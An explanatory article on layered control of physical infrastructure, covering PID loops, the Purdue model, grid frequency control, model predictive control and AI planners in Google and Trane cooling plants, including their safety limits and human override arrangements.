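# Layered control in AI-managed infrastructure and the place of human oversight

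## What is layered control, and who does what in it?

Layered control divides the job of running physical equipment among several controllers, with each layer working over a longer timescale than the one below. Controllers at the bottom move valves, pumps, breakers and generators, reacting within seconds or less. Controllers above them set targets for the lower ones over minutes, hours or days. People watch from a control room and can change the targets or take over. Power grids, water works, railways, refineries and large buildings all run this way. Engineers call the hardware and software involved operational technology. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, published in 2023 by NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as programmable systems that monitor or change something in the physical world. AI systems now do some of the upper-layer work that used to be done by fixed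 rules and people.

### One cooling plant

In the plant that cools a large building, pumps push cold water through the building, where it absorbs heat from the air and comes back warmer. A chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine, takes the heat out of the returning water and passes it to a second loop of water. That loop runs to a cooling tower outside, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat off. Big plants have several chillers, towers and pumps, partly for capacity and partly so that the building can stay open if one breaks down.

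Suppose the water should leave the chiller at 42°F (about 5.6°C). That target is a setpoint. A sensor, here a thermometer in the pipe, measures the actual temperature. An actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or the motor of the chiller's compressor, changes something physical when it receives a command. The low-level controller compares the sensor's measurement with the setpoint and adjusts the actuator to reduce the difference. When the offices fill up after lunch, the returning water gets warmer and the outgoing water drifts to 43°F. The controller makes the compressor work harder, the sensor measures the effect, and the controller adjusts again. This repeating cycle of measurement and adjustment is a feedback loop.

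The standard recipe for the correction is PID control, short for proportional–integral–derivative. If *e* is the number of degrees by which the water exceeds its setpoint, the command to the compressor is

*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d d*e*/d*t*

The *K*ₚ term responds to the current gap, the *K*ᵢ term to a gap that has persisted, and the *K*_d term to how fast the gap is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants when commissioning the plant. The formula doesn't include energy prices or tomorrow's weather, and the controller can work without them. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes similar PID controllers inside the building, which use the cold water to hold room temperatures at their own setpoints.

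Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that in most plants, a rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations decides which machines run and chooses their setpoints, such as the 42. This high-level controller is a planner. Its choices are hard because the best combination of machines depends on the weather and on how much heat the building gives off. In their plant data, two chillers used more energy than one at about 200 tons of heat (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kilowatts, so about 700 kilowatts), but less than one at 800 tons. The best combination also changes as scale and dirt build up inside the heat exchangers, so rules that suited the plant when it opened can be wrong a few years later. Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, let a learned program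 replace the planner on alternate days at two sites. It issued new commands every five minutes, while the low-level controllers went on tracking setpoints as before.

A setpoint is a target value, and an operating limit is a bound that control must respect while pursuing it. A limit can apply to the commands or to the state of the equipment. A limit on commands, such as a minimum water temperature to request, is easy to enforce because the planner can just not send a command that breaks it. A limit on state, such as a maximum pressure, is harder to guarantee because the planner has to predict how the equipment will respond and may be wrong. Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 limits on commands and 24 on state. Writing them down took work, because the facility managers could tell at once whether a situation was acceptable but had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some of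 the limits they supplied left the planner no permissible action.

The operator is the person in the control room responsible for running the system in real time. Operators work through a human-machine interface, usually a set of screens that display measurements and alarms and accept new setpoints. In the cooling experiments, Trane's building management system also had a switch between the ordinary rules and the outside AI. The term "supervisor" can be confusing because control engineers often use it, or "supervisory controller", for the planner, which is a program.

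In advisory mode, the AI planner recommends an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. In closed-loop mode, the planner's commands take effect without anyone approving each one. Published accounts blur this distinction. Luo and colleagues write of setpoint "recommendations", and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also says their agent recommends setpoints, but the building management system accepted the agent's commands automatically, which is closed-loop mode. The term "closed loop" is also ambiguous, because NIST and most control engineers use it for any feedback loop, including a household thermostat. The two meanings are independent, so a chiller's feedback loop is still closed in the engineers' sense even in a plant where a person approves every setpoint change.

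### The Purdue levels

A chiller plant shares its site with other equipment and an office network, and there is usually a head office elsewhere. These are commonly mapped with the Purdue model, which dates from the early 1990s and is named after Purdue University in Indiana. According to the appendices of the Purdue Enterprise Reference Architecture (PERA) guide, the original diagram sorted the tasks of the control system for a whole plant or company. Later versions sort devices and networks. The table follows the version in Santander Pelaez (2023), *Controlling network access to ICS systems*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also adopts this version, with levels 4 and 5 merged, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

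| Level | Name | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Measures and moves the physical process | A water-temperature sensor |
| 1 | Local controllers | Regulates one process automatically | A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs feedback loops |
| 2 | Local supervisory | Oversees a single process or production line | The operator's screen for that process |
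| 3 | Site-wide supervisory | Monitors and supports a whole site or region | A historian, the database that stores past measurements |
| 4 | Business networks | Serves office staff at one site | An office workstation |
| 5 | Enterprise networks | Serves the whole company | The corporate billing system |

Operational technology occupies levels 0 to 3, and ordinary office computing occupies levels 4 and 5. Companies put their firewalls between levels 3 and 4. CISA places SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems at level 2. A control centre uses SCADA software to collect readings from remote sites and send commands back.

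Mathezer points out in *The Purdue Model* that devices at lower levels have more direct access to the process and fewer security features of their own. They depend on the levels above them to block bad commands.

Whether the model still fits is disputed. Mathezer recounts a 2019 conference debate in which Brad Hegrat called it essentially dead because office and plant networks have merged. Joel Langill granted that the network architecture was probably dead but defended the hierarchy as a record of how the pieces are supposed to work together. Cloud services complicate the model. A planner that runs in a distant data centre and sends setpoints to a building's chillers does the work of level 2 or 3 from off site. Langill's point still holds, since the planner's function is the same wherever the computer is. But the levels record only what a device does and what it connects to, not who may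 give it orders.

### A few facts about grids

Electricity grids use the same arrangement under tighter physical constraints. The power that generators supply must always match what customers draw, plus losses. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids, describes each of North America's four large grids as a single machine, with all the generators turning in step. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. When supply exceeds demand, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. When supply falls short, the missing energy is drawn from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. NERC compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain.

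Frequency is therefore the grid's main sign of imbalance, and every generator can measure it locally. Every day, a large generator drops out somewhere and the frequency falls. Most of the remaining generators have a governor, a low-level controller that works much like a car's cruise control. It detects the falling frequency and raises output within seconds, with no instruction from a control centre. Governors stop the fall, but slower, higher-level control is needed to bring the frequency back to 60 Hz.

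Power lines impose a different constraint because they heat up as they carry current. If a line gets too hot, the metal stretches and sags towards whatever is underneath, or suffers lasting damage, so each line has a thermal limit. Operators cannot send power down a chosen line, because it divides itself among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, and most lines have no device to control the flow. To reduce the load on a line, operators have to change which generators run, cut demand, or switch other lines in or out.

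Losing one line can therefore overload others. Suppose two identical parallel lines each have a limit of 100 megawatts and each carry 70. If lightning disables one, the other has to carry 140. If the operator had kept each line to 50, the remaining line would have stayed within its limit, which is why grid planners leave capacity unused in normal operation. The overload doesn't show up in the frequency, which can stay at exactly 60 hertz because supply still matches demand. To anticipate an overload, the operator needs measurements of the flow on each line and a model of the network. A line can often carry an overload for some minutes before it has to be disconnected. If it is disconnected, its power shifts to the remaining lines.

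### Three kinds of AI

"AI" in a control room can refer to quite different kinds of software. A predictive model uses measurements to estimate something, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the chance that a pump will fail this month, but it does not choose an action. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes a typical example, a neural network that forecasts the cooling demand of nine buildings at an Australian university from past demand and the weather. A bad forecast can cause harm only if a person or another system acts on it.

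A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state of the plant. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy from experience. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts the rule to collect more. Formally, it looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of ∑γᵗ*r*ₜ, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. For Luo and colleagues, the state was a list of 50 measurements, the action was a list of 12 setpoints and on/off switches, and the reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. Everything else that people cared about, including the occupants' comfort, had to be handled through the operating limits. In the Australian system, the policy uses the forecaster's predictions for the next 24 hours to choose water flows for four chillers, carries out only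 the first step, and then plans again.

Predicting and deciding can be hard to separate in a control program. At each step, Luo and colleagues' program generated about 100,000 candidate actions, used neural networks to predict each one's energy use and limit violations, discarded any predicted to break a limit, and usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. Most of this is prediction, and a short selection rule turns it into a policy. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which kind of control a system uses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out predictive control.

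A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it a goal and a list of tools, which are programs it can request. An agent investigating a heavily loaded power line might request the current flows from a database, then a simulation with one generator turned down, then another with a different generator turned down. After each request, the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model continues until it has an answer or stops without one. Engineers can set upper and lower bounds on each of a policy's 12 outputs, but an agent's sequence of steps has no fixed length or form, so in practice they control it through the tool list. An agent whose tools only read data can at most mislead an operator. Giving the same model a tool that writes setpoints makes it a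 planner in closed-loop mode.

CISA's survey of AI uses by Purdue level places predictive and other machine-learning models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they often work on data exported from the plant. This was typical practice in late 2025, but no technical barrier keeps language models out of the lower levels once someone connects them to the right tool.

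### Which decisions, and who decides

Rathwell's *What is the Purdue Reference Model for CIM?* explains that the original Purdue model for computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) covered only functions that were "automatable" in the foreseeable future, meaning that people could define them in mathematical or program terms. It left out functions that require human innovation. This boundary works less well now, because a language model will answer a question such as how to weigh a tenant's complaint against the energy bill, even though nobody has written down a rule for it. The boundary also concerned only what engineers could automate, which doesn't settle what they should be allowed to automate.

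In its list of design considerations, NIST holds that human oversight and control of a dangerous process are essential in most safety-critical operations. But it also notes that people may be unable to act as quickly as a process demands, so automatic controllers may be necessary. Both considerations apply to a power grid, sometimes within the same minute.

It is also not obvious who should draw the line. In the cooling experiments, nobody approved individual setpoints, but several groups governed what the AI could do. Facility managers supplied the limits, and engineers from DeepMind and Trane rewrote some that proved too tight. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could alter a command before passing it to the equipment, so whoever programmed those checks also had a say. These people exercised most of their authority in meetings and configuration files, days or months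 before any given command. On a grid, the operator on shift, the owner, the software vendor, the neighbouring operators and the regulator all have some claim to this authority. The central question is therefore which decisions in each layer may be automated, and which of these parties gets to decide that.

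## Why is control split into layers, and how do the layers work together?

How much say a person can have over a decision depends partly on how often it is made, which follows from how engineers divided the control job. The most obvious reason to divide it is speed. A chiller's compressor needs small corrections constantly, whereas the best combination of chillers changes over hours. A single program doing both jobs would have to rework the whole plant's schedule every second, mostly to get the same answer as before. If that calculation took a minute, the water temperature would drift until it finished.

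Size matters too, because the effort of solving an optimisation problem usually grows faster than the number of variables. Suppose it grows with the cube. A problem with 1,000 variables then takes a billion units of effort, while ten separate problems with 100 variables each take ten million altogether, a hundredth as much. The catch is that the ten parts affect one another, so something has to reconcile the answers, usually over several rounds. Lefkowitz (1975), in *Views on the Subject of Multilevel Control*, wrote down the break-even condition. If *C*₀ is the cost of solving the whole problem once, *C*₁ᵢ the cost of solving part *i*, *C*₂ the cost of one round of coordination and *R* the number of rounds, splitting saves effort only when

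*C*₂ + ∑*C*₁ᵢ < *C*₀/*R*

In the example, if coordination adds almost no work, splitting saves work as long as the parts agree within about 100 rounds. Conditions in a running plant keep changing, and each change can restart the rounds. So it's best to divide the system where the parts affect each other least. Lefkowitz gives the example of a steelworks where the boundaries between units had evolved this way over many years of practice.

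Some reasons for splitting control would apply even with unlimited computing power. Findeisen (1978), in *Hierarchical Control Systems*, points out that parts of a system may be far apart, and that sending measurements to a central computer costs money, takes time and can distort them. Some parts belong to organisations, such as neighbouring grid operators, that do not share their information or decision-making. A controller next to the equipment can also respond to a disturbance sooner than a remote one.

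Findeisen's other reason for layering is reliability, meaning whether the system keeps working when one control unit breaks down. If a cooling plant's planner crashes at three in the afternoon, the low-level controller goes on holding the water at 42°F. By evening that may waste energy, but the offices stay cool. This protection is limited because the last setpoint gets more out of date by the hour, and the low-level controller will keep holding a setpoint even if it is a bad one.

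### Lefkowitz, Mesarović and Albus

Findeisen traces hierarchical control to two ideas from the 1960s. Lefkowitz divided one control job by time, which gives a multilayer system. Mihajlo Mesarović and his colleagues divided the goal of a large system into local goals and added a unit to coordinate them, which gives a multilevel system. Most real plants use both kinds of division.

Lefkowitz's example is a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Every second or so, controllers adjust the valves to hold two flows at their setpoints. Over minutes, another loop changes those flow setpoints to hold the temperatures at the top and bottom of the column. Over hours, the temperature setpoints change in response to laboratory measurements of the product. Once a day, somebody chooses the purity of the product according to market conditions. Weekly decisions update the model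 used for optimisation, monthly ones cover shutdowns for cleaning, and yearly ones cover new equipment. Lefkowitz noted that none of this had to be automatic, and that people made more of the decisions in the slower layers.

Mesarović, Macko and Takahara set out the multilevel theory in a paper in the International Federation of Automatic Control's *Control of Large Scale Systems* (1969). Only the lower units, which they called infimal, have direct access to the process. A supremal unit above coordinates them. If it solved the entire problem itself, the lower units would only pass on its orders and there would be no point in having levels. In their view, the challenge is to find a coordination problem that is much simpler than the whole one and still leads to the same answer.

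One of their examples is small enough to work through. Two units affect each other, and each should produce an output of 1. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the control efforts, the outputs are

*y*₁ = 2*m*₁ + *y*₂ and *y*₂ = 2*m*₂ − *y*₁

and the cost of each unit is *m*ᵢ² + (*y*ᵢ − 1)², so that both effort and missing the target cost something. Suppose each unit minimises its own cost on the assumption that the other will supply whatever input suits it. Both then choose zero effort, both outputs are 0, and the total cost is 2. Now let the coordinator charge unit 1 an amount ½*y*₁² for the output it sends and credit unit 2 with the same amount for receiving it. The charge and the credit cancel in the total, but they change each unit's cheapest choice. Unit 1 still makes no effort and unit 2 makes an effort of 2/3. Both outputs come to 2/3, each unit receives exactly the input it had counted on, and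 the total cost falls to 2/3, which is the lowest possible.

The coordinator finds the right charge by comparing the inputs that the units' plans require with the inputs that would actually occur, and adjusting the charge until the two match. Mesarović and colleagues called this the interaction balance principle. They proved that it works under certain conditions, for example when the total cost is the sum of the units' costs and the charges cancel out. Without such conditions, a match may not be the best overall solution.

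At NIST, James Albus and others developed the Real-time Control System (RCS), which began in the mid-1970s as software for a robot arm. *A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Systems Design* (Albus, 1994) describes a factory version with seven levels. The lowest level drives the motors and plans 30 milliseconds ahead. The levels above it plan about 300 milliseconds, 3 seconds, 30 seconds, 5 minutes, an hour and a day ahead. Each plan has around ten steps, and the level below works out the first one or two in about ten times finer detail. All levels plan continually and at the same time.

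Albus also accounted for the time it takes to replan. If a step fails, the part of the level that carries out plans switches immediately to an emergency routine prepared in advance, while the part that makes plans works on a way to recover. People could also fill a place in the hierarchy. In one NIST workstation for smoothing the edges of metal parts, a human operator did the job of the subsystem that secures parts in position. Albus described the architecture as only a framework, in which many of the hard problems remained unsolved.

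### What passes between the layers

The upper layer sends targets down to the lower layer. In Findeisen's account, it does not override the lower layer's decisions about how to meet them. The choice of target variable matters a lot. If a planner sets both the inflow and the outflow of a water tank to 50 litres a minute, the level stays wherever it happened to be, and a 1 percent error in one flow meter adds or removes 720 litres a day without any controller correcting it. If the planner sets the level instead, and a lower-layer controller adjusts the inflow to hold it, the same meter error does no harm.

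The upper layer may also send down limits, such as each unit's share of a scarce supply of power. But to set sensible targets, the planner first needs information from the lower layer about what the equipment can do. *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (2025) addresses this problem for linear systems, whose responses are proportional to the commands. It designs the low-level controller and the planner's limits together, starting from the largest possible gap between the plan and the actual motion. The simplest way to use this gap is to subtract it from the equipment's limit. If a pipe tolerates 10 bar and the pressure can stray 0.3 bar from the plan, the planned pressure can be at most 9.7 bar. The paper's theorem guarantees that commands stay within their limits at every step of the fast controller, but it covers outputs only at the planner's slower steps. Anyone who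 needs the pressure to stay below 10 bar between those steps has to establish that separately.

The lower layer sends measurements up to the layer above. In aircraft, according to Matni, Ames and Doyle's *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024), a guidance layer passes a path down, and the control layer passes back the gap between that path and the actual flight. Findeisen gives the example of a set of water reservoirs. A yearly plan, which lumps the small reservoirs together, sets how much water should be in store at the end of the month. A more detailed monthly plan sets the amount for the end of the day, and a daily plan covers every reservoir. At the end of each day, the next calculation starts from the amounts actually in store. Without that feedback, every daily target would rest on the forecast made at the start of the year.

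The lower layer also has to report when a target is impossible. Suppose the coordinator requests 100 megawatts from a power station that can deliver at most 80. If the station's control program treats the request as a strict condition, its problem has no solution and it produces no command. Findeisen replaces the condition with a penalty that grows with the shortfall. The station then delivers 80 and reports the penalty, and the coordinator lowers the request until the penalty disappears. Until then, a neighbouring unit whose plan assumed 100 gets 80 and may break one of its own limits. The coordinator could instead send only targets that are achievable in the worst case, but Findeisen warns that there may be very few of these, or none.

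### Why the loops need different speeds

Engineers call the arrangement in which one feedback loop sets the target of another a cascade. In the water tank, an outer loop measures the level *h* and chooses a setpoint *r* for the inflow, and an inner loop moves the valve to bring the actual inflow *q* to that setpoint. If the tank has floor area *A* and outflow *d*, and the inner loop closes most of any gap within a time τ, then

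*A* d*h*/d*t* = *q* − *d*

τ d*q*/d*t* = *r* − *q*

Let the outer loop use PID control without the derivative term. With *e* for the amount by which the level is below its target,

*r* = *K*(*e* + (1/*T*ᵢ)∫*e* d*t*)

The integral time *T*ᵢ sets how quickly the outer loop builds up extra correction for an error that persists. Combining the three equations, with a constant target and a constant outflow, gives

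*A*τ*e*‴ + *A**e*″ + *K**e*′ + (*K*/*T*ᵢ)*e* = 0

where each prime stands for one differentiation with respect to time. A standard test for equations of this form, the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, shows that the error dies away only if *A* × *K* is greater than *A*τ × *K*/*T*ᵢ. The tank's area and the gain *K* cancel, leaving

*T*ᵢ > τ

So if the inner loop needs 10 seconds and the outer loop has an integral time of 5 seconds, the level swings further and further from its target, however small *K* is. With an integral time of 100 seconds and a moderate *K*, the level settles with hardly any swing.

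This happens because the inner loop takes time to carry out each request. While the inflow is still rising towards its last setpoint, the level remains low and the outer loop keeps raising the setpoint. By the time the water arrives, the setpoint is far too high. The tank overfills, the outer loop keeps cutting the setpoint while the level stays high, and the next swing is bigger, even though each loop would work well alone. When *T*ᵢ is only slightly longer than τ, the swings shrink, but only slowly, so designers leave a wide gap between the two. The roughly tenfold steps between Albus's levels are typical.

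A wide gap also simplifies the planner's job. If the inflow reaches its setpoint almost at once, the planner can leave the valve out of its model and treat *q* and *r* as the same. Lefkowitz and Findeisen both say that in factories, fast lower loops suppress short-lived effects, so an upper layer can often use a static model, which describes where the plant settles but not how it gets there. Findeisen adds that this works for slow disturbances acting on a fast system. If the planner changes a setpoint before the plant has settled at the last one, a static model gives wrong predictions, so a faster planner isn't always better.

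### Model predictive control

Upper layers often have to prepare for something that hasn't happened yet, such as an expensive hour for electricity. A common method is model predictive control (MPC), which Matni and colleagues list among the usual techniques for the planning layer. At each step, the program takes the latest measurements, predicts how the plant would respond to various sequences of commands, and finds the sequence with the lowest cost that respects the operating limits. It carries out only the first command. Then it measures again and repeats the whole calculation, with the horizon moved one step further into the future. In symbols, it minimises

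∑ℓ(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) for *k* = 0 to *N* − 1, where *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *w*ₖ)

while keeping every state *x*ₖ and command *u*ₖ within its limits. Here ℓ is the cost of one step, *f* is the model of the plant, *w*ₖ is the forecast of outside influences, and *N* is the number of steps ahead.

Suppose a water tank now contains 20 cubic metres, must always keep at least 10, and supplies 20 an hour to customers. The pump can add up to 30 an hour. Pumping costs 10 cents per cubic metre in the first hour, 12 in the second and 40 in the third. A controller that plans only one hour ahead would pump 10, then 20, then 20, just enough to stay at the minimum, and spend $11.40. An MPC program with a three-hour horizon would plan to pump 30, 20 and 0, which costs $5.40.

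The program pumps the planned 30, but customers use 26 instead of 20, so the tank holds 24 instead of 30. The program then plans again from 24, and its horizon now includes a fourth hour, also at 40 cents. Under the new plan, it pumps 30 in the second hour instead of 20, because the tank holds less than expected and cheap water is worth storing. Replanning from the measured level corrects for the extra demand without anyone having to foresee it. But if the forecast underestimated demand every hour, the plans would keep being too optimistic.

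Findeisen described this scheme in 1978 as a "shifted horizon". He also saw the problem that makes both plans in the example finish with the tank at its minimum, which is that nothing after the last hour of the horizon counts. He solved it by requiring the short-term plan to end in a state taken from a longer-term plan. This final state is a target from the layer above, like the end-of-day amounts for the reservoirs.

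MPC can also face limits that no command satisfies, as the AI did in the cooling trials with some of the facility managers' limits. The program then needs a rule for which limits it may relax, or a simpler controller that can take over.

### Three layers on the grid

The electricity grid shows the same principles at work, with a different organisation in charge at almost every level. When a power station fails, the governors on the remaining generators respond first. This is primary control. A governor's droop is the percentage fall in frequency that would make it raise output by the generator's full rating. For a rating *P* and nominal frequency *f*₀, a fall of Δ*f* produces an increase of

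Δ*P* = (*P*/droop) × (Δ*f*/*f*₀)

A 1,000-megawatt generator with 5 percent droop on a 50-hertz grid adds (1,000/0.05) × (0.1/50) = 40 megawatts when frequency falls by 0.1 hertz, provided it has that much capacity in reserve. Generators with the same droop share the response in proportion to their size, without any communication. If each governor were instead set to restore exactly 50 hertz, tiny differences between their meters would cause some to raise output while others cut it.

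The drawback of droop is that the frequency stays low. Suppose 25 such generators are running when another one, producing 1,000 megawatts, fails. The 25 have to add 40 megawatts each, so the frequency settles at 49.9 hertz, ignoring the small drop in demand that a lower frequency causes. The governors can't bring it back to 50 hertz, because at that frequency they would add no extra power.

Secondary control removes the remaining error. Large grids consist of areas with separate operators, and the operator of the area with the shortage should be the one to make it good. To tell whose shortage it is, each operator calculates an area control error:

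ACE = (actual net exports − scheduled net exports) + *K*Δ*f*

Here Δ*f* is the actual frequency minus 50 hertz, and *K* is the area's primary response in megawatts per hertz. Suppose the failure was in area A, which has 10 of the 25 generators, and area B has the other 15. Area A's 10 generators add 400 megawatts, and the other 600 flow in from B. *K* is 4,000 for A and 6,000 for B. For A, the error is −600 + 4,000 × (−0.1) = −1,000 megawatts, which matches the lost generation. For B, it is 600 + 6,000 × (−0.1) = 0, so only A's secondary controller acts. It raises the setpoints of power stations in its area by 1,000 megawatts in total, the frequency returns to 50 hertz, and the primary response in both areas fades out.

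According to ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, primary reserves typically respond within 30 seconds. Every 4 to 10 seconds, a secondary controller reads its area's error and sends automatic instructions to secondary reserves. ACER's *Implementation framework for the European platform for the exchange of balancing energy* (2025), from the EU's energy regulators, requires these reserves to reach full output within 5 minutes, a standard that took effect in December 2024.

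The same framework adds a layer above the area controllers. Operators send their needs, the offers of local power stations and the limits on cross-border flows to a shared European platform. An algorithm selects which offers to use, and each operator activates those offers in its own area. The algorithm's top priority is to meet as much of the need as possible, and economic benefit comes third. If the algorithm produces no result or an operator loses its connection, fall-back procedures apply.

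Tertiary control reschedules generation to free the faster reserves for the next failure. In Europe, operators do this mainly with manually activated reserves, which must deliver within 12.5 minutes, according to ENTSO-E's *FAQ from Stakeholder Workshops*. Older overviews, such as a slide by TERRE (2023), also show a slower class called replacement reserves. TERRE, the project that ran the European platform for these reserves, had to end because new EU rules let companies trade across borders until 30 minutes before delivery, which left too little time for its process (TERRE, 2024). ENTSO-E closed the project at the end of March 2026.

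| Control loop | Time in Europe | Can a person make each decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Primary: governors respond to frequency | Typically within 30 seconds | No |
| Secondary: the area controller corrects the control error | New instructions every 4–10 seconds, full output within 5 minutes | No, though a person can watch it and step in |
| Tertiary: operators call on manual reserves | Full output within 12.5 minutes | Yes |
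| Scheduling: markets and operators plan generation | Hours to days ahead | Yes |

A person could read one value of the control error in four seconds, but nobody could divide the correction among dozens of power stations every four seconds for a whole shift. At that level, people can only set the controller's parameters beforehand or switch it off.

These loops hold the frequency close to 50 hertz most of the time. According to ENTSO-E, the frequency in continental Europe was more than 0.05 hertz off for 13,922 minutes in 2025, about 2.6 percent of the year, against a target of at most 15,000. Some deviations come from the top layer. When market schedules change on the hour, power stations start and stop together, and the faster loops have to correct the imbalance. Conflicts between layers can do much more damage than these deviations.

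### What layering costs

One objection to strict layers is that they waste money. The planner uses a simplified model, updates its targets only occasionally, and keeps a margin from every limit to allow for the lower layer's errors. The low-level controller will follow a setpoint that has become uneconomic. A single optimiser with all the measurements and a full model could avoid these losses.

Findeisen accepted that a layered controller cannot be strictly optimal, and wrote that the designer has to weigh the lost performance against the cost of computing and communication. But he also showed that the loss is sometimes zero. In a continuously stirred chemical reactor, yield rises with the volume of liquid, so the best level is always a full tank. An ordinary level controller set to full capacity can maintain that level without any optimisation while the plant runs. The same method works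 wherever the best operating point lies at a fixed limit. If the best point moves from one limit to another as conditions change, an upper layer has to detect the change and switch targets.

Matni and colleagues go further and argue that a layered system can outperform any of its layers working alone, because fast parts tend to be simple and rigid, and parts that can plan tend to be slow. This is a good argument against running a power station entirely by MPC or entirely by governors. It doesn't show that layers would beat an optimiser that was both fast and fully informed, and cheaper computing makes such an optimiser more feasible. Even so, faster chips don't reduce the time signals take to travel to a remote substation, and a central program is still a single point of failure.

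Where the boundaries between layers should go is much less certain. Findeisen wrote in 1978 that theory could determine the number of layers and the right horizon for each only case by case. In 2024 Matni and colleagues were still calling for a rigorous theory of layered design, and they listed how to treat uncertainty across layers among the open problems. The boundaries in today's plants, including those between people and automatic controllers, come mostly from engineering practice, and there is no proof that they are in the right place.

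## What happens when AI sets the targets for ordinary controllers?

Cooling plants offer the best evidence on this question, because companies have let learned planners run them live and published results. In most of these plants, AI takes over only the planner's job, but this also changes the operators' job.

### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2018

Google's first system only gave advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes training an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all make the same prediction, on data that thousands of sensors had already recorded. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the program could check whether a recommendation would break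 an operating limit.

At a live data centre, PUE fell when engineers turned the recommendations on and rose when they turned them off. Google reported a 40 percent cut in cooling energy and a 15 percent cut in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1. The saving is a small share of the site's total electricity use. With a hypothetical starting PUE of 1.12, the overhead would fall from 0.12 to 0.102, and total electricity use would fall by about 1.6 percent.

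The 40 percent figure is still the industry's best-known benchmark, according to *AI cooling optimization* (2026) by Uptime Institute, a data-centre research and advisory company. The evidence for it is not very solid. Google's published graph covers one "typical day" of testing, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics have faulted the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

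Under this first system, operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out themselves. They learned some useful habits from it, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines instead of fewer. But they told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) presents closed-loop mode as the answer to that request. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud reads the sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the one that would use the least energy within the safety limits. It sends the commands to the data centre, where the local control system checks them and carries them out. A person approving every set of commands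 would have to do so 288 times a day.

Google listed eight safeguards. Two apply before a command reaches the equipment. The program discards actions whose effects it predicts with low confidence, and two separate layers check the rest, first against limits the operators wrote and then against the local system's own limits. Two more apply while the AI is in control: the system monitors continuously for violations, and the cloud program and the plant stay in constant communication. The other four deal with taking control away from the AI. If the AI breaks a limit, the system switches automatically to a neutral state, and it does so smoothly to avoid jolting the equipment. The ordinary rules serve as a backup, and a human override takes precedence over anything the AI does.

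The operators stopped approving actions and instead set limits on what the program could do unsupervised. They watched the plant and could end AI control at any time. People exercised most of their authority well before the program issued a given command, as they did in the later trials with Trane. Google also confined the program to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

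The reported savings in energy per ton of cooling rose from 12 percent at the launch of closed-loop mode to about 30 percent nine months later. Meanwhile, the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million, and Google credited the improvement to the extra data. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was impressed that the AI had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. But the savings were measured against the plants' own past performance, so changes in weather, computing load or equipment could account for some of the rise. The graph also plots a trailing twelve-month figure, which would make even a sudden improvement look like steady learning.

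*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* questions whether this was reinforcement learning, and the doubt remains because Gamble and Gao's description would fit model predictive control (MPC) just as well. MPC was in use for a similar job. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a system by Nevena Lazic and colleagues that learned a linear model of a data-centre floor through random but safe exploration, then used MPC to set fan speeds and water valves. However, Luo and colleagues call their own algorithm reinforcement learning and write that it resembles the one in Google's data centres. That statement comes from people at the company, but it lacks the detail needed to settle the matter. Their paper is still the best public description of how such a planner chooses an action.

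### How the planner in the Trane trials chose an action

Luo and colleagues chose the planner's 50 measurements from the 176 available. Some of the planner's 12 outputs were continuous, such as a chiller's water temperature (between 40 and 52°F) or the flow of water to the towers. Others were whole numbers, such as how many pumps to run.

Even with four values for each continuous setting, there are about 10 million combinations. The program had about a minute to choose one. It removed those that broke a limit on commands, which left around 100,000, and concentrated on small changes from the previous command.

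For each candidate, ten neural networks made 25 predictions, one for energy use and one for each of the 24 limits on the state of the equipment. For a maximum temperature, for instance, a network predicted the sensor's highest reading over the next 15 minutes. The networks had the same design but started from different random weights and received the training data in different orders. Their predictions tend to differ more in situations unlike the training data, so the spread of the predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty.

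The filter uses this spread as a safety margin. If μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ their standard deviation and *u* the upper limit, the program keeps a candidate only if

μ + ασ ≤ *u*

for every limit. For a minimum, the test works the other way round. The multiplier α sets how cautious the filter is, and Luo and colleagues used α = 1.

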